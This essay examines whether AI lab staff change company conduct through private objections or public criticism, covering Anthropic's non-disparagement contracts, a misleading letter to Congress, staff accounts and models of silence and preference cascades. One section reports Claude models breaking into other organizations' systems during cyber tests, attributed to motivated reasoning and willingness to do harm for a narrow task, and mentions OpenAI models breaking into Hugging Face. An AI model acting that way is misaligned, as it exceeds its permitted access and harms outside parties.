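At the end of June, Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, said in a public comment that Anthropic had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to disparage the company or mention the promise. He said he was confident of this from private information. In early July Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied to the comment. He wrote that Anthropic had included standard non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements by default, and in some contracts outside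 the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said the company had recognized that this conflicted with its mission and had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since June 1. He added that anyone who had signed such an agreement was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people raising safety concerns.

So the order of events was:

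1. In mid-May, the press exposed OpenAI's terms.
2. On June 1, by its own account, Anthropic began removing its own.
3. At the end of June, Habryka made his accusation.
4. In early July, Anthropic told former employees that they could speak.

Anthropic's review began about a month before anyone publicly accused the company, so Habryka can't have prompted it. But it began about two weeks after the scandal at OpenAI, so Anthropic's lawyers are unlikely to have thought of it entirely on their own. Public criticism of one lab seems to have prompted its rival to check its own contracts. A former OpenAI employee who worried in May that speaking out would only help competitors would probably not have predicted this.

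Habryka's comment still had its own effect. As far as McCandlish described it, the review covered the standard forms, and Anthropic had not announced it. One reader asked why the company had waited for an accusation instead of disclosing the practice as soon as the news about OpenAI broke. At both companies, then, staff were apparently already correcting the paperwork for people who would leave later, and publicity brought relief to people who had already left.

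McCandlish's statement also needed correcting. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Habryka answered that the ones he had seen clearly forbade it. A former employee who left in mid-2022 confirmed that his agreement had explicitly barred him from discussing its existence or terms, though he thought McCandlish might not have known. Anthropic then wrote that it was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement," and it released that former employee from his agreement entirely.

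Other readers defended the company. One who ran a startup said severance letter templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm both contained such clauses. The stakes were also much lower than at OpenAI, because someone who refused to sign Anthropic's agreement would usually give up a few weeks or months of extra pay. This makes bad intentions less likely but doesn't explain why internal objections hadn't fixed the problem earlier.

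The contracts may explain it. During the argument, a current Anthropic employee said he had read his contract carefully and found no such clause. Another reader pointed out that current OpenAI staff would not have seen their company's terms either, because those terms came in the exit paperwork. Even if Anthropic's leaders were willing to listen, hardly anyone was in a position to object, since most people with influence inside the company didn't know about the clause and those who knew had left and promised not to mention it.

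When seven of Anthropic's founders were negotiating their departure from OpenAI in 2020, the two sides discussed whether they could speak ill of each other in public afterwards, according to 量子位's *Altman与Dario闹掰内幕曝光，信息量巨大* (2026), a Chinese article based on Kevin Roose's reporting for The Atlantic.

McCandlish ended his statement by asking readers to "keep up the pressure on us and other AI developers." This was easier to say to outsiders than to a subordinate, but it is a strange request if public criticism harms the safer lab as much as its loyal employees fear.

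### The letter to Congress and the leaked bill

The letter to Congress on Nathan Calvin's list concerned tests of Claude's hacking abilities. A company that built these tests for Anthropic had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but mistakenly connected it to the real internet. Claude then broke into other organizations' systems. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on July 30, 2026. In the letter, it blamed the faulty setup rather than Claude's goals.

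On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gave a less comfortable explanation. It attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A member of Congress who read the letter would have thought the fault lay in the test and not in Claude. A defender of the letter could reply that a model that harms strangers while trying to finish its assignment doesn't have bad goals, only poor limits on how it pursues them, but that would still be a problem with the model.

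Anthropic added that it had described both problems in earlier system cards, so some of its staff knew enough to correct the letter before it went out. They may have objected and been overruled, objected later and succeeded, or never seen the draft. Calvin and Amodei agree that the episode was a mistake, but in Mowshowitz's summary neither identifies who got the company to change its position. The retraction therefore doesn't show whether private objections or public pressure worked.

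Preparing for outside review did produce one clear result in the same affair. Anthropic had found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. In August, its staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, when they noticed a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth break-in, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had carried out in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

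Outside pressure clearly came before the change to the draft federal AI bill. The text leaked to the press around the weekend of October 17, and Stanciuc reported that by the following Tuesday the company had said it would revise it. In the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, Anthony Cimino said the draft put ideas the company had been advocating for months into legal language. If staff objected before the leak, they didn't stop the draft from reaching Congress. But few people at the company had seen it, and its own safety researchers may not have, so, as with the exit contracts, staff who didn't know about the document couldn't object to it.

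### Arguing inside Anthropic

Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic from late 2022 until about mid-2023, remembers that the company welcomed argument and that its leaders were "very responsive to criticism." It had about forty people when he arrived. When the company brought in a surprise sushi chef one evening, a co-founder complained on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would rather they served rice and beans.

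Even so, Vendrov kept his largest objection mostly to himself. The company had told him that he could help set its strategy for beneficial uses of AI. By November he had found that the main decisions were already made, and that Anthropic was pursuing dull uses, such as automating customer support, to earn money for bigger models and more research. He also couldn't see how its approach to alignment would work for much more capable systems. He writes that he swallowed his doubts because his colleagues were brilliant and he knew from experience that he was too fond of his own grand theories.

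In December a friend told him he was obviously unhappy there. He agreed and felt that the company was not doing what mattered, but he wrote that he couldn't win any of the arguments. He concluded that he needed to work harder and find stronger evidence. When he told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on the projects he believed in, the manager suggested working longer hours to do both those projects and what the company needed.

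Vendrov lost because the company's way of settling disagreements favored people with worked-out arguments, and he had a strong feeling that something was wrong. No one forbade him to speak, and he doesn't describe saving his influence for later, so he wasn't caught in the effectiveness trap. One night he lay awake over the character that Anthropic and OpenAI had both given their assistants, which a critic had compared to a traumatized bureaucrat. He wrote in his journal that he didn't know why the character was bad, only that it was. At two in the morning he messaged the critic, whom he had never met, and they talked it over on the phone.

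Vendrov's managers may have been right. Companies can't change course every time an employee has a bad feeling, and he was new and junior. He was also recalling events from three years earlier, and his view of the company had changed considerably since then. In *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, Vendrov (2026) writes of a "fear-greed complex" that had paralyzed him there. Still, if someone had surveyed the staff that winter about whether leaders listened to criticism, he would presumably have answered yes.

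In the discussion of Anthropic's contracts in 2024, an employee gave a more confident account of how he would report a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He said that in practice he would post in the most suitable Slack channel, as people occasionally did with minor questions, and he was very confident that the company would welcome more serious reports too. He would also be comfortable going directly to Dario or Daniela Amodei about anything he could imagine coming up, and he believed that either would listen fairly and follow up.

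He also described the anonymous reporting process. Staff could write a report on an outside company's platform, attach documents, and receive a password to check for replies. The report went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then McCandlish, or to the board, where Daniela Amodei was responsible for it. Another commenter, from outside the company, asked how anybody was supposed to use this to complain about her brother, the chief executive. The employee thought it would be fine in practice but saw the difficulty, and said he would suggest adding another board member.

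Both men described a much smaller company. By November 2026 Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees, and former employees told Nolan that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. A new engineer may still be able to message Amodei on Slack, but Amodei can't argue with 5,000 people the way he could with forty.

Some employees also think their leaders have stopped listening. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) summarizes a November 24 Axios report based on more than two dozen interviews with anonymous sources. Rank-and-file staff at both labs worried that models used internally were becoming too powerful ever to release safely, and suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning to act on this. But some staff wanted to halt all training of new models, while others were sure that people would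 always be able to keep control. Even if leaders had listened to both groups, they would have had to disappoint one of them, and its members might well have told a reporter that they had been ignored.

### Why private successes are hard to see

None of the changes described so far is a clear case of a company giving way to private objections from staff. The closest is from OpenAI in 2017. According to 量子位, the company needed money as Elon Musk withdrew, and its leaders considered an international coalition that would build advanced AI and share the benefits. The plan, code-named "Countries," turned into something closer to an auction, in which governments including those of the United States, China and Russia would pay to compete for early access. Dario Amodei, then an employee, warned in internal emails that this would feed rivalry between countries and that OpenAI could lose control over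 how they used the technology. He also asked how a company that sold access this way could still claim to serve all of humanity.

OpenAI later shelved the plan. Amodei's emails may have been the reason, or the leaders may have realized that the governments were unlikely to pay. The public learned of his objection about nine years afterwards, and only because Roose had interviewed more than 150 people for a book and obtained internal messages. If Amodei had objected only in conversation, there might be no record of it.

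Successful private objections are hard for outsiders to see. When an employee asks her manager to finish a test before a model is released and the manager agrees, the company's announcement is accurate and nobody outside has anything to notice. The employee has no reason to publicize the exchange and may have promised not to. Her manager won't want to announce that the company nearly released a model too early. But if the manager refuses, the employee may eventually resign and explain why, or talk to a journalist.

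The visible cases could be misleading. Suppose that over several years a lab's employees make 100 serious objections in private and 10 in public.

| | Private objections | Public objections |
|---|---|---|
| Made | 100 | 10 |
| Led to a change | 50 | 4 |
| Successes that outsiders hear about | 0 | 4 |
| Failures that outsiders hear about | 5 | 6 |

Private objections worked half the time in this example, and public ones worked less often. But an outsider who counted only the known cases would see that all five private objections had failed, while four of the ten public criticisms had succeeded. Based on those counts, she would advise the next employee to go to the newspapers without objecting privately first.

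Even a complete count of outcomes would not make the comparison between private and public objections fair. People usually go public after a private objection has failed, so public critics tend to raise the faults that the company least wants to fix. A 40% success rate for public criticism could therefore be more impressive than a 50% rate for private objections.

Defenders of restraint can say that staff win important arguments all the time where outsiders can't see them, but they could say the same if staff never won any. Employees are in a slightly better position to judge because they can ask colleagues for examples. An employee who has heard for three years that the leaders listen, but can't name a single decision that an objection changed, has reason to think her own objections may have little influence.

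It can also be wrong to credit a change only to internal objections or only to outside pressure. An employee who has complained about a contract for a year may get it changed the week a newspaper writes about a similar one, because the article gives her manager a reason to act quickly. The reporter and the employee would each credit their own efforts, but the company might not have acted without both.

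### What a lab could publish

A lab could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a short account once or twice a year of the safety concerns its staff had raised. Anthropic could include one in the Risk Reports it already publishes regularly. At a minimum, the account would cover how many concerns staff raised, how serious they were, how long the company took to answer, and whether it changed its decision, rejected the concern with reasons or left the matter open. Ideally, it would also include how many concerns reached the board and how many of the rejected ones later proved justified.

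The number of reported concerns would be hard to interpret on its own, because a lab with 200 might have worse problems than a lab with five, or staff who were less afraid to report them. The outcomes matter more, but a company could make them look better by counting every trivial request it granted, so it would have to define in advance which concerns are serious. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check a sample of the cases if the company let them see the original messages.

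For each important case, the lab should also record what it had planned to do before anyone objected. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the objection changed the decision. The dispute over Anthropic's contracts would have been much easier to judge if the company had published a note, dated June 1, explaining what it was changing, who had asked for the change, and whether former employees would benefit.

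Privacy is the main difficulty. If only one team knew about an unfinished test, a published description of the complaint would identify the person who made it. To avoid this, a lab could group small categories together, delay the details for a year, or leave them to an auditor. Anonymous reports on an outside platform are easy to count, but the Anthropic employee expected to raise most things on Slack, where a concern can begin as a casual question and nobody logs it. Somebody would have to decide when a conversation had become an objection, preferably the person who raised the concern.

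Figures like these would give the researcher with the deleted draft a realistic estimate of the chance that writing to her manager will work. They would still leave out the concerns people never raised, which are the ones the effectiveness trap produces. To find those, the lab would need an anonymous survey asking staff whether they had held back a serious objection in the past year, and why. Vendrov's doubts in November 2022 would have shown up only in the survey.

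## What outsiders can learn when insiders hold back

People outside a lab see only what it announces and what its staff say in public, even if staff win many arguments in private. A regulator, customer or job applicant who wants to know whether the lab keeps its safety promises can ask whether anyone inside has complained. The answer is useful only if staff would have complained when they had reason to.

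Nolan noticed that, until September 2026, departing staff had mostly rebuked OpenAI. Anthropic may have given its staff less to complain about, or its staff may have been more reluctant to complain, and an outsider could not tell which.

### What an outsider can infer from silence

An example with invented numbers shows how much the difference matters. Suppose an outsider is 70% confident that a lab keeps its safety promises, and an insider knows whether it does. If the lab keeps its promises, the insider raises a false alarm 5% of the time, perhaps because she misunderstood something. If the lab breaks them, a candid insider speaks out 60% of the time, while a loyal insider, who worries about helping worse labs, speaks out only 10% of the time.

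Now suppose the insider says nothing. To see what the outsider should conclude, imagine 1,000 labs like this one, 700 that keep their promises and 300 that break them. Insiders stay silent at 95% of the labs that keep their promises, or 665 labs. At the labs that break their promises, insiders stay silent at 40%, or 120 labs, if they are candid, and at 90%, or 270 labs, if they are loyal.

| | Candid insider | Loyal insider |
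|---|---|---|
| Silent, and the lab keeps its promises | 665 | 665 |
| Silent, and the lab breaks its promises | 120 | 270 |
| All silent cases | 785 | 935 |
| Share of silent cases where the lab keeps its promises | 85% | 71% |

The candid insider's silence raises the outsider's confidence from 70% to about 85%, but the loyal insider's silence raises it only to 71%.

Staff reluctance to criticize also hurts a lab that keeps its promises. If its staff had been candid, the absence of complaints could have earned it 14 more points of confidence from outsiders. The researcher who deleted her draft was thinking about the harm her post might do in one case where the lab had done something wrong. She probably wasn't thinking about all the cases where it did nothing wrong and got no credit, because outsiders knew that people like her would have kept quiet anyway.

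If the outsider doesn't know that the insider is loyal, he makes a different mistake. He assumes she is candid, so when he hears nothing from her, he becomes 85% confident when he should be 71% confident. Her silence misleads him even though she has said nothing false.

Usually he won't know which kind of insider he is dealing with. If he thinks half the staff are candid and half are loyal, he should expect silence at 195 of the 300 labs that break their promises, and his confidence should rise to 77%. Because he can't tell the two groups apart, the loyal half make the candid half's silence less reassuring. This damage builds up even though each employee does little of it and can reasonably ignore it when deciding whether to post.

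An outsider learns little more from the silence of many loyal employees than from the silence of one. If ten candid insiders independently chose to stay silent, he could be almost certain that the lab kept its promises. If ten loyal insiders did the same, his confidence would rise only to 80%. But loyal employees don't decide independently, because the same belief that rival labs are worse keeps all of them quiet. If whatever silences one of them silences the rest, his confidence would be 71% whether ten employees stayed silent or a thousand.

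Praise from loyal insiders is also weaker evidence. Suppose candid and loyal insiders both praise a lab 80% of the time when it keeps its promises, but when it breaks them, the candid insider praises it 20% of the time and the loyal one 70%. If an outsider starts out 70% confident that the lab keeps its promises, praise from the candid insider should raise that confidence to 90%, and praise from the loyal one to only 73%. Jacob Coxon was therefore more convincing when he called Anthropic the most responsible player while resigning from it than a contented employee would have been saying the same thing.

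Criticism from a loyal insider can be unusually convincing. An alarm from the candid insider cuts the outsider's confidence to 16%. If loyalty also makes false alarms rarer, say one in 200, an alarm from the loyal insider cuts it to 10%. So she may be right that her words would do more damage than a habitual critic's, since they would be better evidence.

### When listeners can see through silence

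The economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981) that under certain conditions a listener doesn't need insiders to be candid. He considered a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove anything he says about it, but may leave things out.

The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose every lab gets a score from 1 to 5 and can either publish its true score or say nothing. A lab with a 5 publishes. Readers then know that a silent lab scored 4 or less, so a lab with a 4 publishes too, to avoid being grouped with worse ones. Labs with a 3 and then a 2 follow for the same reason. Only a lab with a 1 gains nothing by publishing, so readers can treat a missing score as a 1.

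Outsiders can draw conclusions from an unpublished score only if they know the lab has one, could trust it if it were published, and know that publishing it wouldn't be much of a burden for the lab. A test that a company has publicly promised to run before each release comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. If the company then publishes a system card with no result for that test, outsiders can reasonably assume the worst until it explains.

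Outsiders can't treat an individual employee's silence as a sign of bad news, because they don't know what she knows. The accounting researcher Ronald Dye analysed this problem in 1985, for managers and investors. When investors can't tell whether a manager has any news, a manager with bad news can stay silent and look like the many who have none. Investors can't punish his silence without also punishing managers who have nothing to report.

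At a large lab, this effect could be as strong as loyalty. In the earlier example, the insider always knew whether the lab kept its promises. Suppose instead that only one employee in five would know, and that the others never raise an alarm. A candid employee chosen at random would then speak out at 12% of the labs that break their promises and 1% of those that keep them. After hearing nothing from her, the outsider should be 72% confident that the lab keeps its promises. He learns about as little from her as he would from a loyal employee who always knows.

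Milgrom's seller also withholds information only because it would make the product look bad. Lab staff hold back good news as well, because of confidentiality agreements or because they dislike writing in public. If outsiders treated every silence as an admission of guilt, they would condemn labs that had done nothing wrong.

In practice, people probably read too little into silence. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (2021), Ginger Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had one player see a secret number and choose whether to reveal it to a second player, who had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was higher, so low numbers tended to stay hidden. The second player knew all this and still, on average, guessed too high when the first revealed nothing. Someone reading about an AI lab has much less information and may never wonder what its staff left out.

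Outsiders may soon depend on staff even more. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use. One of them, at a nonprofit, called this a big risk factor "because there's just less information." Customers and independent testers can find faults in a model they can use, but if a company never releases the model, they have to rely on the company and its employees.

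### Private fears and public statements

People can also hide an opinion by stating a milder one. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification, which means misrepresenting what you want or think because of social pressure. He used it to explain why the communist governments of Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989 and then fell within months. Many citizens who disliked their government had pretended to support it, so each underestimated how many others disliked it too.

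Kuran used a simple model to show how suddenly this can change. In a version with ten researchers, each will speak out once enough others have. The first needs nobody else, the second and third each need two people to have spoken, and the next six need three through eight, respectively. The tenth needs ten, so he never speaks. The first researcher speaks, nobody follows, and she appears to be alone in her view. If the second becomes slightly bolder and needs only one person before him, he speaks too. That is enough for the third, whose statement is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine have spoken. Their private opinions have hardly changed, but an outsider who counted statements would believe that opinion at the lab had been transformed.

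Kuran wrote mainly about people who feared punishment or disapproval. A loyal researcher may fear neither, but she could still wait for colleagues to criticize the lab first, because her criticism would do it little extra harm once several of them had spoken.

Coxon complained that senior people sounded measured in the press but were afraid in private, a pattern similar to preference falsification. A few days after he resigned, he told the BBC that staff who had stayed were frightened too, according to The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026). He named nobody, and outsiders couldn't check what people had told him in private. But the Axios reporters who covered his resignation had been talking to dozens of people inside Anthropic and OpenAI for months, and they also thought these people sounded "increasingly spooked and concerned."

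The replies from Evan Hubinger, Samuel Marks and others could then be the start of a preference cascade, in which people rapidly begin to state views they had kept private, each encouraged by those who spoke before. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said he had left in June over similar concerns, according to Novara Media's *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. His case fits this pattern well if he hadn't said so publicly before September.

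Hubinger fits it less well, because ten months earlier he had published a long essay about his worries, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). He wrote that current models seemed pretty well aligned but that he remained very worried about future ones. The essay was a public version of a document he had written for colleagues about a month before. He thanked Marks and Joe Benton, among others, for discussing or commenting on it, so all three Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon had some part in a public discussion of the problem long before Coxon resigned.

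Other prominent people had spoken openly about the danger. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, had put the chance of human extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Dario Amodei had spoken in 2025 of a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly." In July, more than a thousand lab employees signed "Pacing the Frontier". One of them, John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it, which people in Kuran's model don't have before a cascade.

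By September, then, lab staff could hardly have been hiding that they were worried, though they may still have been hiding how worried they were. Hubinger says he is very worried in an essay with a calm title, but in his reply to Coxon he says that AI could kill all humans. Coxon had complained about this kind of difference in phrasing. But people write more bluntly in a short post than in a long essay, whether or not they are holding anything back, so the comparison is only weak evidence for his complaint.

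If there was a preference cascade, it concerned the dangers of AI in general. Nobody at Anthropic followed Coxon by describing an unfinished test or a misleading announcement. An outsider who was 70% confident in August that the company kept its safety promises had little reason to change that estimate in September, even if he now knew much more about insiders' fears.

### The availability cascade

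Kuran also helped develop the rival explanation. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), which he wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, starts from the finding that people judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of examples. When people hear about a danger more often, it seems more likely to them and they talk about it more, so others hear about it more too. A belief can spread this way far beyond what the evidence supports.

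Two days after Coxon resigned, Lichtenberg (2026) applied this to him in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Lichtenberg counted at least four earlier occasions since 2023 when more senior people had given much the same warning with less effect. So the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than they were, or less, since a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

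Lichtenberg notes that public opinion in the United States turned against data centers in February and March 2026, and that by September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos poll thought building them rapidly was not a good thing. People already angry about electricity bills may have been readier to believe that AI companies were risking their lives, although the two complaints are largely unrelated.

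A reporter for Fortune (2026) wrote that the warning reached her group chat with other journalists, none of whom covered technology, and that an arts reporter asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse." She thought Hubinger's quick agreement underlined how serious the situation was, but she wanted more information from Coxon, and "receipts." Axios' reporters likewise called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise," though they thought it would be reckless to ignore people who had seen unreleased models. The software engineer Bryan Cantrill titled his reply to Coxon "The contagion of fear" (Willison, 2026).

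This explanation fits the arts reporter better than it fits Hubinger. He had worked on the problem for years and explained his reasons publicly, so he is unlikely to have picked up the idea from a viral post. It may also explain why the replies impressed people so much, since readers who saw three Anthropic researchers agree with a fourth could easily have counted four separate confirmations. But the three who replied work at the same company and discuss each other's arguments, so they probably share many of the same reasons and mistakes. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three people who had studied the question separately. Silence from ten loyal employees is likewise weaker evidence than silence from ten independent ones.

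Kuran and Sunstein also thought people repeat a popular belief to stay in good standing with others. This could produce preference falsification in the opposite direction. After Hubinger put the risk above 10%, a colleague who privately put it at one in a thousand might have kept quiet for fear of seeming complacent. Outsiders would then have overestimated how much the staff agreed, and the hidden disagreement would have been no easier for them to notice than hidden fear.

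### What a survey could settle

Public statements can't separate the two explanations, because both predict that more people will voice alarm. Private opinions could. If someone had anonymously surveyed the staff of the leading labs in early September and again a few weeks later, each explanation would have predicted different answers:

| Question | If staff had been hiding their fears | If repetition spread the fear |
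|---|---|---|
| How likely is an AI catastrophe? | About the same both times | Higher the second time |
| How worried are your colleagues? | Too low at first, then more accurate | Higher, perhaps too high |
| Would you state your view in public? | More say yes | The worried say yes more often, the doubtful less |

The timing of a survey would matter, because staff were also getting real news. A researcher surveyed in June and October might have become more worried because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in between. That would be a sensible response to evidence, not a cascade of either kind, so a good survey would ask people what had changed their minds. Both kinds of cascade could also play a part, if senior staff admitted old fears and newer colleagues then adopted them.

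No one appears to have published a before-and-after survey of this kind. The interviews by Field and colleagues come closest to a "before" measurement. They took place in August and September 2025, a year before Coxon resigned, and the researchers kept participants anonymous. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, which counts against the idea that the viral posts created the worry.

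It is much weaker evidence about lab staff in particular. Only seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company at the time, and four more had worked at one before. Since five people didn't name that risk, we can be sure only that at least two of the seven current employees did. The team invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to talk. It found many of them through papers on self-improving AI or because someone recommended them as having thought deeply about the subject. People who were bored by the question or forbidden to discuss it presumably didn't take part.

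Larger surveys cover the whole field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly to find out whether a public debate dominated by a few powerful voices reflected researchers' views in general. In November, Sandle (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That one figure can't show whether opinion had changed since the summer. Field and colleagues found that academic researchers were more sceptical than lab researchers about explosive growth in AI abilities, so academics' answers are a poor substitute for those of lab researchers and can't reveal what Anthropic's employees are keeping to themselves.

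*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey of researchers at the frontier labs, followed by a pledge to walk out that would take effect only if enough people signed. The initial list has seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. In terms of Kuran's model, the pledge would let people reveal how many others they are waiting for without anyone having to go first. The survey could be useful even if nobody walked out, since staff would learn how many colleagues shared their concerns.

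To measure criticism of a particular lab, the survey would also have to ask something like "Has your company broken a safety promise without telling the public?" Few people would answer yes if they thought anyone could trace it to them. Social scientists can get around this with a method Stanley Warner first proposed in 1965. In a simple version, each employee secretly flips a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. A yes then doesn't incriminate anybody. But if 60% of the staff say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 of those points. The other 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of the staff think the company has broken a promise.

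An anonymous survey protects employees who are afraid, but loyal employees may still refuse to answer or falsely deny seeing broken promises, because a bad result would embarrass the company even if nobody knew who had said what. The organizers could partly solve this by surveying several labs at once and publishing only the combined result. As with a joint letter, no lab would be put at a disadvantage to the others, so a loyal employee would have less reason to lie. Outsiders would learn how often staff across the labs see broken promises, though not at which lab.
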